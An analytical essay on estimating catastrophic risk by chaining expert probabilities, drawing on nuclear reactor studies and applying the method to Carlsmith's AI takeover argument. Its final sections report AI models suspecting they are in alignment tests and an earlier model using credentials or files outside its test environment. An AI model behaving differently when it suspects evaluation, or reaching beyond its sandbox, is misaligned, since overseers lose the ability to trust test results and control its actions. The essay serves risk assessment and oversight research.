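Small mismatches can compound in a long chain. Six steps have five joins, and if the wording at each join inflates the total by a factor of 1.3, the result is 3.7 times too high. Mismatches in random directions would partly cancel out, but those in one model may well push the total in the same direction, since the same analyst usually writes all the questions. Murray and colleagues also warn that experts who imagine different ways of completing narrow steps may produce a total that doesn't correspond to any coherent scenario.

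To prevent this, the analyst can describe the situation at the end of each step and copy the description word for word into the next question. In the example, the description would include which computers the criminals control and whether anyone has noticed them. The analyst can then ask a few experts to judge two neighbouring steps as a single event. If they put the combined chance at 17% while the separate answers multiply to 42%, the experts have probably made different assumptions about the situation between the two steps. They could also disagree about one step, so the analyst should ask them for their reasons.

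Having the same people judge every step also reduces mismatches, and SaferAI kept one group of experts throughout its ransomware study. But one person's optimism or pessimism can then affect the whole chain. Using different experts for each step makes their errors more independent but gives them more chances to misunderstand one another. A reasonable compromise is to have several people judge all the steps and specialists check the steps they know best. The analyst can then check whether people who give high answers at one step also do so at others. Analysts could do the same for the reviewers of the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about AI takeover. This check can reveal errors that differ between people, but not a mistake that everyone shares.

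## Routes left out, model error and checks on the total

Even if experts judge every step correctly and the steps fit together, the total covers only the routes to the harm that the analyst has thought of. Suppose a harm can happen in three mutually exclusive ways, with probabilities of 2%, 1% and 3%. An analyst who models only the first two gets a total of 3% instead of 6%. Jackson and colleagues warn that, because of such omissions, many AI risk models may give only a lower bound on the risk.

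However, a total is a lower bound only if the estimates in it aren't too high. If the analyst had put the first route at 8%, the total would be 9%, which is too high even though a route is missing. An analyst who calls a total a lower bound therefore needs separate evidence that the estimates aren't too high.

### How people judge an incomplete diagram

People tend to underestimate how much an incomplete diagram leaves out. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe an experiment, which they had published in 1978, that showed college students a fault tree of reasons why a car might not start. The full version had branches for the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief, plus one for "all other problems". Two more groups saw versions with three of the named branches removed. All the students estimated how many of every 100 starting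 failures belonged to each branch they saw. If they had noticed what was missing, they would have moved those failures to "all other problems".

| Who judged, and which branches were missing | "Other" on the full diagram | "Other" on the shortened diagram | What "other" should have been |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
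| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The students who saw the first shortened diagram moved only about 16% of the missing failures to "other" and spread the rest over the branches they could see. The mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average, moved about 41%. Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics almost as insensitive as the students, but the difference suggests that their knowledge helped. Only 29 mechanics took part, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more were less biased but still adjusted too little.

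The last column comes from the answers of people who saw the full diagram, not from repair records. If people spread their answers over whatever categories they see, the full diagram may have distorted these answers too. Either way, the diagram influenced the estimates. In a second study, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start.

A reviewer who sees a diagram with three routes to catastrophe will therefore probably underestimate both the risk from other routes and the total risk. Adding a box for "other routes" won't fix this, since the students had one and still made this mistake. It's better to have reviewers list every route they can think of before they see the model.

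Comparing independent lists also gives a rough estimate of how many routes everybody has missed. Suppose one team lists 12 routes, another lists 10, and six are on both lists. The second team found half of the first team's routes. If it also found about half of all routes, there are about 20 in total. The two lists together contain 16, so about four are missing from both. Ecologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. The real number of routes is probably higher, because obvious routes tend to end up on both lists, which makes the lists look more complete than they are. The method also can't show how likely the missing routes are.

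### Searching for missing scenarios

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose a more organised search. One team writes detailed stories of AI catastrophes, including what causes them and what might prevent them. Insurance underwriters then estimate how likely each story is and how much damage it would do. Decision-makers receive a summary, and the process starts again. Each round should produce at least rough estimates for some catastrophes that nobody had imagined before.

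US insurers already do part of this. A government terrorism insurance programme has asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive bomb in Atlanta, with the place, time and wind direction specified. No such attack had happened, but the insurers could work out which of their customers would be affected.

Carpenter and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that, under certain assumptions about costs, their process gives better risk estimates than relying on past events alone. Most AI threat models already include events that have never happened, so past events alone are a weak baseline. A fairer test would be whether underwriters find and price routes that ordinary threat modellers miss.

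Vivid stories might also make people overestimate the risk. Slovic and colleagues warn that discussing an unlikely danger makes it easier to imagine, and so makes it seem more likely, whatever the evidence. They give the example of recombinant DNA, where leading researchers soon regretted raising remote risks in public. Carpenter and colleagues expect instead that having to put a probability on a detailed but implausible story will restrain excessive pessimism. They also want to keep the underwriters independent of the writers, which should help because people may be too easily convinced by a story they have just written.

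Analysts could test which effect is stronger by giving half of the underwriters a short version of a scenario and the other half a long one. The long version describes a narrower event, so it can't be more likely. If the underwriters give it a higher probability, the detail is misleading them. Analysts also need to group similar stories before adding up their probabilities, or they will count the same route several times.

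### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear power offers the best-documented case of experts estimating the risk of a disaster before one had happened. In 1972, the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of reactor accidents to advise Congress on a law about insuring against them. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, published the final report in 1975 as the Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400.

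The study's analysts drew event trees for failures such as a broken pipe, and used fault trees to calculate each safety system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. They then estimated how far the radiation would spread and how many people it would harm. They put the chance of a core melt, in which a reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. The commission said in a press release that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to cause fatal accidents than other human activities.

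After complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the commission appointed outside experts, led by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the method sound but found the uncertainty "greatly understated". They couldn't tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Missing routes and poorly modelled common causes lowered it, while cautious assumptions and the study's failure to allow for operators who improvise during an accident raised it. The total was therefore not a reliable lower bound, even though the study left out some routes.

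The group accepted that no event tree or fault tree can be complete in a mathematical sense. Analysts should instead be able to show that what they omitted adds little to the risk. The group wasn't convinced by the Reactor Safety Study's treatment of fires and earthquakes as negligible. A fire at the Browns Ferry plant had already damaged all five of a reactor's emergency cooling systems because their cables ran too close together. The study was also so hard to follow that outside experts struggled to check its calculations.

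In January 1979, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted these findings. It withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and stated that it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. Staff could still use the method to compare designs or types of accident, but they could not base a regulatory decision mainly on the study's probabilities. The commission also supported wider use of such analysis, and a handbook on fault trees that it later published cites the Lewis group's advice to expand that use.

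The following month, the commission's chairman told Congress that the industry's safety record, about 440 reactor-years of commercial operation, supported the regulator's approach (Hendrie, 1979, *Testimony of Chairman Joseph M. Hendrie, US Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). But at 95% confidence, that many reactor-years without a core melt rule out only rates above about one in 150 per reactor-year. The study's estimate was more than 100 times lower than that, so it depended almost entirely on the model.

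A month after this testimony, the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A routine fault shut the reactor down, and then a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators, who were poorly trained and worked in a badly designed control room, repeatedly misdiagnosed the problem and reduced the emergency cooling.

The Reactor Safety Study was right that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed much of the risk, and the accident at Three Mile Island combined all three. Regulators had concentrated instead on the sudden break of a very large pipe. Six months before the accident, the Lewis group had complained that neither the regulator's research nor its rules adequately reflected the study's finding.

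### What later accidents say about the estimate

If the true rate of core melts was one in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of having one within 440 reactor-years was only 2.2%. But ending the count at an accident makes the estimate look worse than it was. American plants have now operated for roughly 5,000 reactor-years, and Three Mile Island is still their only core melt since the study appeared. At the study's rate, the chance of at least one core melt in that time is about 22%, so the American record gives little reason to reject the estimate.

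The worldwide record is worse. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, accidents have melted or destroyed the cores of five large power reactors, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is one per 4,000 reactor-years, five times the study's rate. However, a single tsunami caused all three Fukushima meltdowns, and the study covered only American designs, which were very different from Chernobyl's. Counting Fukushima as one accident brings the total to three. If the true rate was one in 20,000, the chance of at least that many would be about 8%. The estimate was probably too low for the world's reactors, but perhaps not by more than a factor of ten. Fukushima also supports the Lewis group's doubts about earthquakes, since the earthquake's tsunami knocked out backup power for several reactors at once.

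AI risk models are unlikely to do as well as reactor models. Reactors keep the same basic design for decades, while AI abilities change within months. Engineers can also count how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail. Jackson and colleagues point out that traditional risk assessment assumes analysts can list most ways of failing in advance, which is much harder for general-purpose AI used in open-ended settings. And unlike a stuck valve, an attacker or an AI system with harmful goals might look for a way around the backup system.

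### When the model itself is wrong

A missing route is one kind of model error, meaning error from the structure of a model as opposed to the numbers put into it. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is conditional on the argument behind it being sound. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(harm given sound model) × P(sound) + P(harm given unsound model) × P(unsound).

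Suppose a model gives a risk of one in a million. There is a 1% chance that the model is unsound, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The total is then

0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. More than 90% of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so making the model's own numbers more precise would hardly help.

The correction matters most for very small probabilities. Mueller's less generous calculation, which assumed 20 equal barriers, gave nuclear terrorists a one in 3.5 billion chance of success. If there is even a 0.1% chance that this model is wrong and Bunn's 5.6% is right, the overall chance is at least one in 18,000. By contrast, if a model gives 10% and has a 1% chance of being unsound, in which case the risk would be 20%, the total rises only to 10.1%.

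Ord and colleagues argue that doubts about a model should raise a tiny risk estimate, because almost any alternative to it is higher. The effect reverses for near-certain predictions, where such doubts should lower the probability.

An argument can fail through its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate of 20–40 million years for the age of the Earth failed because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats the planet. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out an important reaction. They predicted 4–8 megatons and got 15. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. The probability that the whole argument is sound is

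P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Multiplying invented values of 98%, 95% and 99% gives 92%, which leaves an 8% chance of a serious flaw. In an AI threat model, the theory might be that test scores reflect how useful an AI is to criminals, while the model is the list of steps and branches.

Such flaws are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Ord and colleagues treat this as a minimum, since many flawed papers don't warrant retraction. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained mistakes. A 1% chance of a serious flaw seems too low for an AI threat model, which has no established theory and little data behind it.

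Long arguments have more places to go wrong. A safety analysis for an American particle accelerator put the yearly chance of one kind of world-destroying accident below two in a billion, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had only a 0.01% chance of error, the whole argument would have a 0.3% chance of being flawed. Physicists found a flaw in the safety case after the accelerator had been running for five years. Correcting it lowered the estimated risk to below one in a trillion a year. Because a machine can be safe even when the argument for its safety is unsound, the formula needs a separate probability of harm if the model is unsound.

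Ord and colleagues admit that this probability is usually the hardest to estimate. A direct estimate by people who haven't seen the model is a reasonable starting point, since it is roughly the estimate we would have if the model turned out to be worthless.

### Checks that don't need a catastrophe

Analysts can check parts of the calculation in a model of an AI catastrophe, although each check catches only certain errors. They cannot validate the model by waiting to see how often catastrophes occur.

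Sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the result moves. SaferAI's three calculations for its ransomware model gave between 150 and 400 attempts per group per year. With the other inputs fixed, yearly damage across that range goes from $78 million to $209 million. If the share of victims who pay varied between 20% and 40% instead, damage would only go from $97 million to $111 million. Better data on attempts would therefore be far more useful than better data on payments. But changing the inputs can't reveal a missing route, because every result comes from the same formula.

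Jackson and colleagues also suggest using Shapley values to check whether the ranking of factors is stable. Shapley values divide an increase among the factors behind it by averaging each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could change. Suppose AI doubles the number of attacks and triples their chance of success, so that damage rises from $1 million to $6 million. If the attacks increase first, they add $1 million and the higher success rate adds $4 million. In the other order, the attacks add $3 million and the success rate adds $2 million. On average, the attacks account for $2 million of the increase and the success rate for $3 million. If the ranking stays the same with other experts' numbers, the model is at least consistent, though it could still be wrong in the same way each time.

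Analysts can test a model's structure by building several models with different structures. The 22 experts at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper broadly agreed that the field will need to do this. Weather forecasters combine models by giving more weight to those that have predicted better, but AI risk analysts have no record of how well their models predict catastrophes. Agreement between models is also weak evidence if they share the same doubtful assumptions.

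An analyst can choose arguments that don't share a weakness. Physicists who studied whether the Large Hadron Collider could create dangerous black holes first argued that any black holes it created would evaporate at once. In case that theory was wrong, they also argued that black holes able to destroy the Earth quickly would already have destroyed certain dense stars, which cosmic rays hit constantly. Each argument has weaknesses, but there would be danger only if both failed.

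Experiments can test single parts of a model. Jackson and colleagues recommend comparing a trial's result with the model's estimate before adding the result to the model. The Active Site trial allows such a comparison for Righetti's bioterrorism model. Its results make a gain of more than about seven percentage points from mid-2025 AI unlikely, which suggests that those models had not crossed Righetti's ten-point threshold. The comparison is imperfect because most participants were undergraduates, while Righetti's threshold concerns graduates.

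Backtesting compares a model's predictions with past incidents. Even a model of catastrophes usually predicts smaller events too, and Ord and colleagues recommend checking those predictions. If a model predicts an average of two moderately damaging attacks a year and eight happen, the model is probably wrong, since the chance of eight or more would be about one in 900 if it were right. But Jackson and colleagues report that sources disagree widely about how much damage incidents cause, and that records of software flaws usually don't show whether AI played a part. The baseline of attacks made without AI is also disappearing, and once most attackers use AI, records of recent attacks can't show how well they would do without it.

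Comparing the model's total with experts' direct estimates can help find missing routes. If experts who gave a higher estimate can name a route that the model lacks, the analyst can add it. If they can't, they may be overestimating the total, or they may sense a danger that they can't yet describe. This check works poorly with people who have already seen the model, because they tend to forget what it omits.

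Someone else should also repeat the calculation. Ord and colleagues consider this the most effective way to remove many errors, and it would have caught the mislabelled column in Righetti's tables. Outsiders must be able to follow the model to do this, which they could not do with the Reactor Safety Study. Jackson and colleagues say analysts should also track the evidence for each assumption and update the model when that evidence changes, instead of waiting for a fixed date.

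### Ranking safeguards and clearing a system

The number of these checks a model has to pass depends on its use. An analyst deciding which safeguard to buy first only needs a model that ranks the safeguards correctly. Suppose one model predicts that safeguards A, B and C would prevent $40 million, $15 million and $5 million of damage a year, while another predicts $4 million, $2 million and $0.5 million. The predictions differ by a factor of about ten, but A is the best first purchase under either model if the three cost the same.

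Missing routes can mislead even someone who only wants to rank safeguards. Suppose the modelled routes add up to a 2% risk and an unknown route adds 3%. A safeguard that halves the modelled risk reduces the total from 5% to 4%, which is a fifth rather than half. Another safeguard that blocks part of the unknown route might reduce the total more. Attackers may also switch to the unknown route when the first safeguard blocks the others.

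Showing that an AI system's risk is below a threshold is much harder, because it requires an upper bound on the risk. A lower bound can justify a restriction if it exceeds the threshold, but it cannot show that a system is safe enough. Suppose a regulator allows a yearly risk of at most one in 10,000, and the estimate from a risk model is one in a million. If there is a 5% chance that the risk model is unsound, and the risk would then be 1%, the total is about one in 2,000, five times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to show, with evidence that doesn't depend on the risk model, that the risk is below about 0.2% even if the model is unsound.

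Current rules don't settle which kind of estimate a developer must produce. According to Jackson and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to model and estimate the systemic risks of their most advanced systems. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the code doesn't define that term. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to publish their assessments and planned safeguards. The law covers risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither sets a maximum acceptable probability.

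Without such a limit, two developers could assess the same system and reach opposite conclusions because one compares a lower bound with its threshold and the other first adds an allowance for missing routes and model error. Regulators could prevent this by requiring developers to say whether each figure is a lower bound, a central estimate or an upper bound, and to show how they allowed for what the model omits. California's definition does allow some testing of risk models, since cyberattacks have already caused more than $1 billion in damage without AI. Developers shouldn't use a model to clear a new system if it can't roughly reproduce how often that happens.

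The people who check a model also need to be independent of those who built it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission praised its own study as "soundly based" in 1975, and exposing the study's problems took pressure from Congress and an outside group. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop argued that no organisation should both provide services to an AI developer and later audit that developer. Some wanted developers to build the baseline risk models and outside evaluators to use their own information to challenge those models.

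## Applying the method to AI takeover

The best-known attempt to divide an AI takeover into steps is the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which gives six premises that together imply an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. Such an event need not kill anyone, so his probability estimate isn't directly comparable with estimates of extinction risk.

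The premises concern AI systems that Carlsmith calls APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware). They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from having power over people.

The table compares his probabilities with rough figures that Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, gave in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, and with those of a group of superforecasters who reviewed the argument in 2023.

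| Premise, assuming the ones above it | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares | Superforecasters, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 90% | 58% |
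| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in this way and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| All six multiplied | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Carlsmith did not have much confidence in the 5%. Low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. In May 2022 he raised it to more than 10% but gave no new figures for the premises, so readers can't tell which ones he had changed his mind about.

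The table shows where the superforecasters disagreed with him. They gave the first three premises a combined chance of 42%, twice his 21%, but gave the last three only 0.5%, compared with his 25%. They thought dangerous systems were quite likely to be possible, but doubted that these would do enormous damage, that people would fail to stop them, and that people losing power would be so bad. They gave the whole argument a 1% chance, five times the product of their six figures. Combining their answers separately for each premise may explain part of this gap.

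### Who could judge each premise

Forecasts of AI progress, which bear on the first premise, have been too low more often than too high. Such forecasts may soon be unnecessary. AI agents have solved a Millennium Prize problem and taken over AISI's hardest test network, so the systems of late 2026 arguably meet much of Carlsmith's definition.

The second premise is also easy to check, because companies' incentives show in what they build and use. Carlsmith's main doubt was that systems able to plan might not be very useful, which now looks unlikely. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that Claude writes a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic adds to its products.

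If the first two premises are true and Carlsmith's other figures stay the same, the total is

0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.099, or about 10%.

But the other figures should probably change. Carlsmith chose them partly because people might have 50 years to learn how to make such systems safe. Soares, too, would give humanity much better odds if the systems arrived after 2070.

The third premise compares the difficulty of two engineering problems. Alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, know the most about that difficulty, but nobody has tested whether they can judge it. Theory hasn't settled the matter either. Thorstad's *What power-seeking theorems do not show* presents five challenges to mathematical results that others have used to argue that AI systems with many different goals would seek power. Thorstad also reviewed Carlsmith's argument and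 gave the third premise a 0.1% chance.

Testers can measure parts of the fourth premise, such as how often current models do things they shouldn't. But they have no examples of the damage it describes, which equals about six Hurricane Katrinas.

The fifth premise depends largely on how society would respond. Soares expects people to ignore any warning, and predicts that even Covid-19 won't lead governments to stop dangerous research on viruses. Carlsmith points instead to the reactions to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, which were far smaller disasters. These hand-picked examples can't settle the question. Historians could study the responses to many disasters, but none involved an opponent that might be more capable than the people responding.

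The sixth premise depends partly on values. Knowing more about AI wouldn't settle whether a future controlled by AI systems could be good, so a forecasting record is little help in judging this premise.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Critics say this kind of argument tends to produce overall probabilities that are too low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, calls the mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. His main example is a 2015 forecast by the statistician Nate Silver, who listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, which made the overall chance about 2%. When Trump had passed four of the stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of passing the last two, but the odds on prediction markets were 74%.

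Yudkowsky blames three mistakes. People don't change their view of the world enough when they imagine the earlier stages have happened. They treat a stage as required when the outcome could happen without it. They also avoid probabilities such as 95% because they sound overconfident, so a long enough list of stages can make almost anything look unlikely.

These mistakes are real, but one forecast, chosen when it was already going wrong, can't show how common they are. Yudkowsky also criticised Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics will work. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities, and that he wanted to see more examples of how well the approach works before anyone called it a fallacy. None of the experiments described earlier tested such a long chain of steps.

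Soares argues that if people try to look reasonably uncertain at every step, n steps will give an overall probability of around 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three, and Carlsmith's 5% lies in between. But Carlsmith had also restated the argument with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is only weak evidence against Soares's explanation, because Carlsmith deliberately kept the two versions consistent.

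Soares's total fell from 77% with three premises to 69% with six. It moved in the direction he predicted, but the change was far smaller than his disagreement with Carlsmith. Researchers could measure how the number of premises affects the total by randomly giving people different versions of the argument. The shortest could be the two-premise version that Svarc discusses in *Defending Alignment*: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity.

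Carlsmith defends dividing the question into steps because a single question can hide how many things have to happen. In his reply to Soares, he gives the example of someone who wins the lottery and soon afterwards is struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. Anyone who did not multiply the probabilities would miss how unlikely this is. He thinks the analyst should choose steps that reflect the actual number of separate conditions, and make any important common cause its own step. He also accepts part of the criticism, and was considering a higher probability for the fifth premise because a world that has already suffered $1 trillion of damage may be close to losing control completely.

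Carlsmith also agrees that some of the steps are optional. Someone might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong incentive, or people might get alignment wrong even if it is easy. He doubts that such routes account for much more than half of the risk. If they accounted for half, his 5% estimate would become 10%.

### What survival requires

Soares objects that Carlsmith lists the conditions for catastrophe but not those for survival. Suppose that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem and a competent research community. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, its chance of survival is

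0.5 × 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.225, or 22.5%.

Someone who lists what catastrophe requires may therefore conclude that it is unlikely, while someone who lists what survival requires concludes that survival is.

Carlsmith replied that humanity might survive even if one of these conditions failed. For instance, if it still had a 20% chance whenever at least one failed, its overall chance would be

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.2 = 0.38, or 38%.

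Treating optional steps as required can therefore make an estimate too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose figures for the six premises multiply to 30%, made a related point in another review. He argued that the premises lead people to imagine one AI system and ask whether it would take over, while lasting safety requires that nobody builds and uses a system that would. If ten developers each have a 3% chance of losing control of such a system, the chance that at least one developer does is 26% if their failures are independent, but 3% if they always fail together. Carlsmith agreed with Lifland about what safety requires, but thought that estimating the chance of a good future in general would bring in too many other subjects, such as people misusing AI that works as intended.

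The chances of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%, so an analyst can check a model of one against a model of the other. One group of experts can estimate the probabilities of the steps that catastrophe requires, while another does the same for survival. If the first group's estimates imply a 5% chance of catastrophe and the second's imply a 22.5% chance of survival, the total is only 27.5%, so at least one of the models is incomplete.

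### Reviewers who give high answers throughout

Reviewers who gave a high probability to one of Carlsmith's six premises tended to give high probabilities to the others. An analysis of their answers found positive correlations for 13 of the 15 pairs of premises. If each correlation were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, 13 or more would be positive only 0.4% of the time.

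But the correlations are not independent, because they all come from the same dozen or so people. One very worried reviewer and one very optimistic one could make most of the correlations positive. The analysis also had to fill in figures for Soares, who had reviewed the shorter version, and it used high values for five premises. A better test would shuffle the answers to each premise among the reviewers many times and count how often at least 13 correlations were positive.

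The pattern has a large effect on the total, whether or not it is statistically significant. Nine reviewers gave figures for all six premises. Averaging their answers to each premise and then multiplying the averages gives 5.6%. Multiplying each reviewer's own answers and then averaging the totals gives 11.2%, twice as much. Almost three quarters of that comes from two reviewers, whose figures multiply to 44% and 30%. The pattern shows that reviewers' judgements of the premises are correlated, which doesn't establish that the events themselves are.

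### Using distributions instead of single figures

Bates's essay *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* argues that single figures are misleading when people's estimates differ by orders of magnitude. Bates surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk about a version of Carlsmith's argument that assumes someone has built artificial general intelligence. Multiplying the average answers for each step gave 18.7%. Bates then ran 5,000 simulations, each of which picked one person's answer at random for each step and multiplied the chosen answers. Just over half of the results were below 3%, while about 5% were above 50%.

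Bates's headline figure, 1.6%, is the geometric mean of these results. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 30%, the overall chance of catastrophe is the ordinary average, 15.5%, but the geometric mean (the square root of the product) is 5.5%. Because Bates drew the answers independently, the ordinary average of the simulations should be close to 18.7%, so the survey answers don't imply that the chance of catastrophe is only 1.6%.

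Bates took the method from a paper on the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no alien civilisations. The spread of results changes the answer there, because the question is how likely a very low result is. If a coin toss decided whether there would be ten billion alien civilisations or none, the average would be five billion, but there would still be a 50% chance that we are alone. The question about AI, by contrast, is about the average risk.

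A geometric mean also depends heavily on the lowest answers. For the nine reviewers who gave figures for all of Carlsmith's premises, the geometric mean of their totals is 1.2%. Leaving out Thorstad, whose total was 0.00002%, raises it to 4.7%. The ordinary average changes much less, from 11.2% to 12.6%.

Bates acknowledges that the method fails if the answers to different steps are correlated, and the answers from Carlsmith's reviewers seem to be. The model also assumes that only one dangerous system is ever built, which leaves out Lifland's point about many developers.

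The essay is more useful for showing which steps matter. The 14 respondents who considered themselves experts gave a total of 29.6%, compared with 18.7% for the whole group. About three fifths of that difference comes from one step, whether an AI system that can already do a lot of damage would go on to disempower humanity, which the experts put at 76% and the whole group at 57%.

### Claims that outsiders can check

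AI developers have begun to publish risk reports about their current models. These reports replace the question of whether AI will take over by 2070 with narrower claims about what a particular model can do and how it behaves. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses Anthropic's argument that two Claude models had a "very low but not negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning actions the models take on their own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

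Outside reviewers don't always accept a developer's reasoning. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found the evidence about a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally clear but in need of more analysis in places. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development.

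Faster AI research leaves less time to notice and fix problems that could lead to a takeover. According to Benzinga, Anthropic said in its August 2026 report that AI had made its research significantly faster but probably not twice as fast. METR's November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. A separate METR review concluded that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration.

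Anthropic's estimate compared its research speed with what it would have been without AI, while METR's compared recent progress with earlier progress. Despite this difference, METR could test a claim readers would otherwise have had to take on trust. Readers still have to trust METR, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers speed up.

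*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the same report, says that Anthropic raised its risk rating for misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less confidence, because its models now do too well on the best tests for the results to be informative. Such ratings can't be used directly in a calculation like Carlsmith's, because one reader may take "low" to mean 1% and another 0.01%. A developer could fix this by giving a range of probabilities for each claim.

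The August report also disclosed that a gap in one of Anthropic's automatic filters went unnoticed for 11 months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, finds this openness encouraging, as long as the company isn't leaving out the worst problems. Outside access makes omissions like that easier to detect. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents used inside their companies.

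### When a model suspects a test

Tests of a model's behaviour are most informative if it behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), a precondition for takeover is that some systems can distinguish training from real use. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it acts as intended, in 96% of cases.

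A model that suspects a test may still behave as it normally would, but testers can no longer assume that it does. Suppose they see no bad behaviour in 1,000 runs. If the model behaves the same way in real use, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.3%. But if it suspected a test in 960 of those runs, and only the other 40 show its normal behaviour, they can only be 95% confident that the rate is below about 7%. Even this may be too optimistic, since the model may also have suspected a test in some of those 40 runs without saying so.

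A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence about its goals even more. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has harmful goals, and that a model without them passes a test 99% of the time. A pass lowers the 10% to about 2% if a model with harmful goals would pass only 20% of the time, but only to 9.6% if such a model would recognise the test and pass 95% of the time. Repeating the test hardly helps if the model recognises it every time.

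This makes improvements hard to interpret, as results from Anthropic show. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, but it was also more likely than other recent Claude models to say it suspected a test. Some of the improvement could therefore come from recognising tests. Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3%, and voiced such suspicion less often, which suggests that better behaviour explains at least part of the improvement. Records of real use would be stronger evidence than either result.

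### The steps that nobody can yet test

Evidence about the first two premises does little to settle the disagreement over takeover. With both set to 100%, the remaining four multiply to 81% for Soares, 10% for Carlsmith and 0.3% for the superforecasters. The highest figure is about 280 times the lowest, compared with 330 times when all six premises are multiplied.

Testers and security engineers can supply evidence on parts of the other premises, but nobody has a tested record of judging the goals of future AI systems or how society would respond to a system already causing great damage. An analyst should therefore show how the overall estimate depends on those judgements instead of reporting only a single number.

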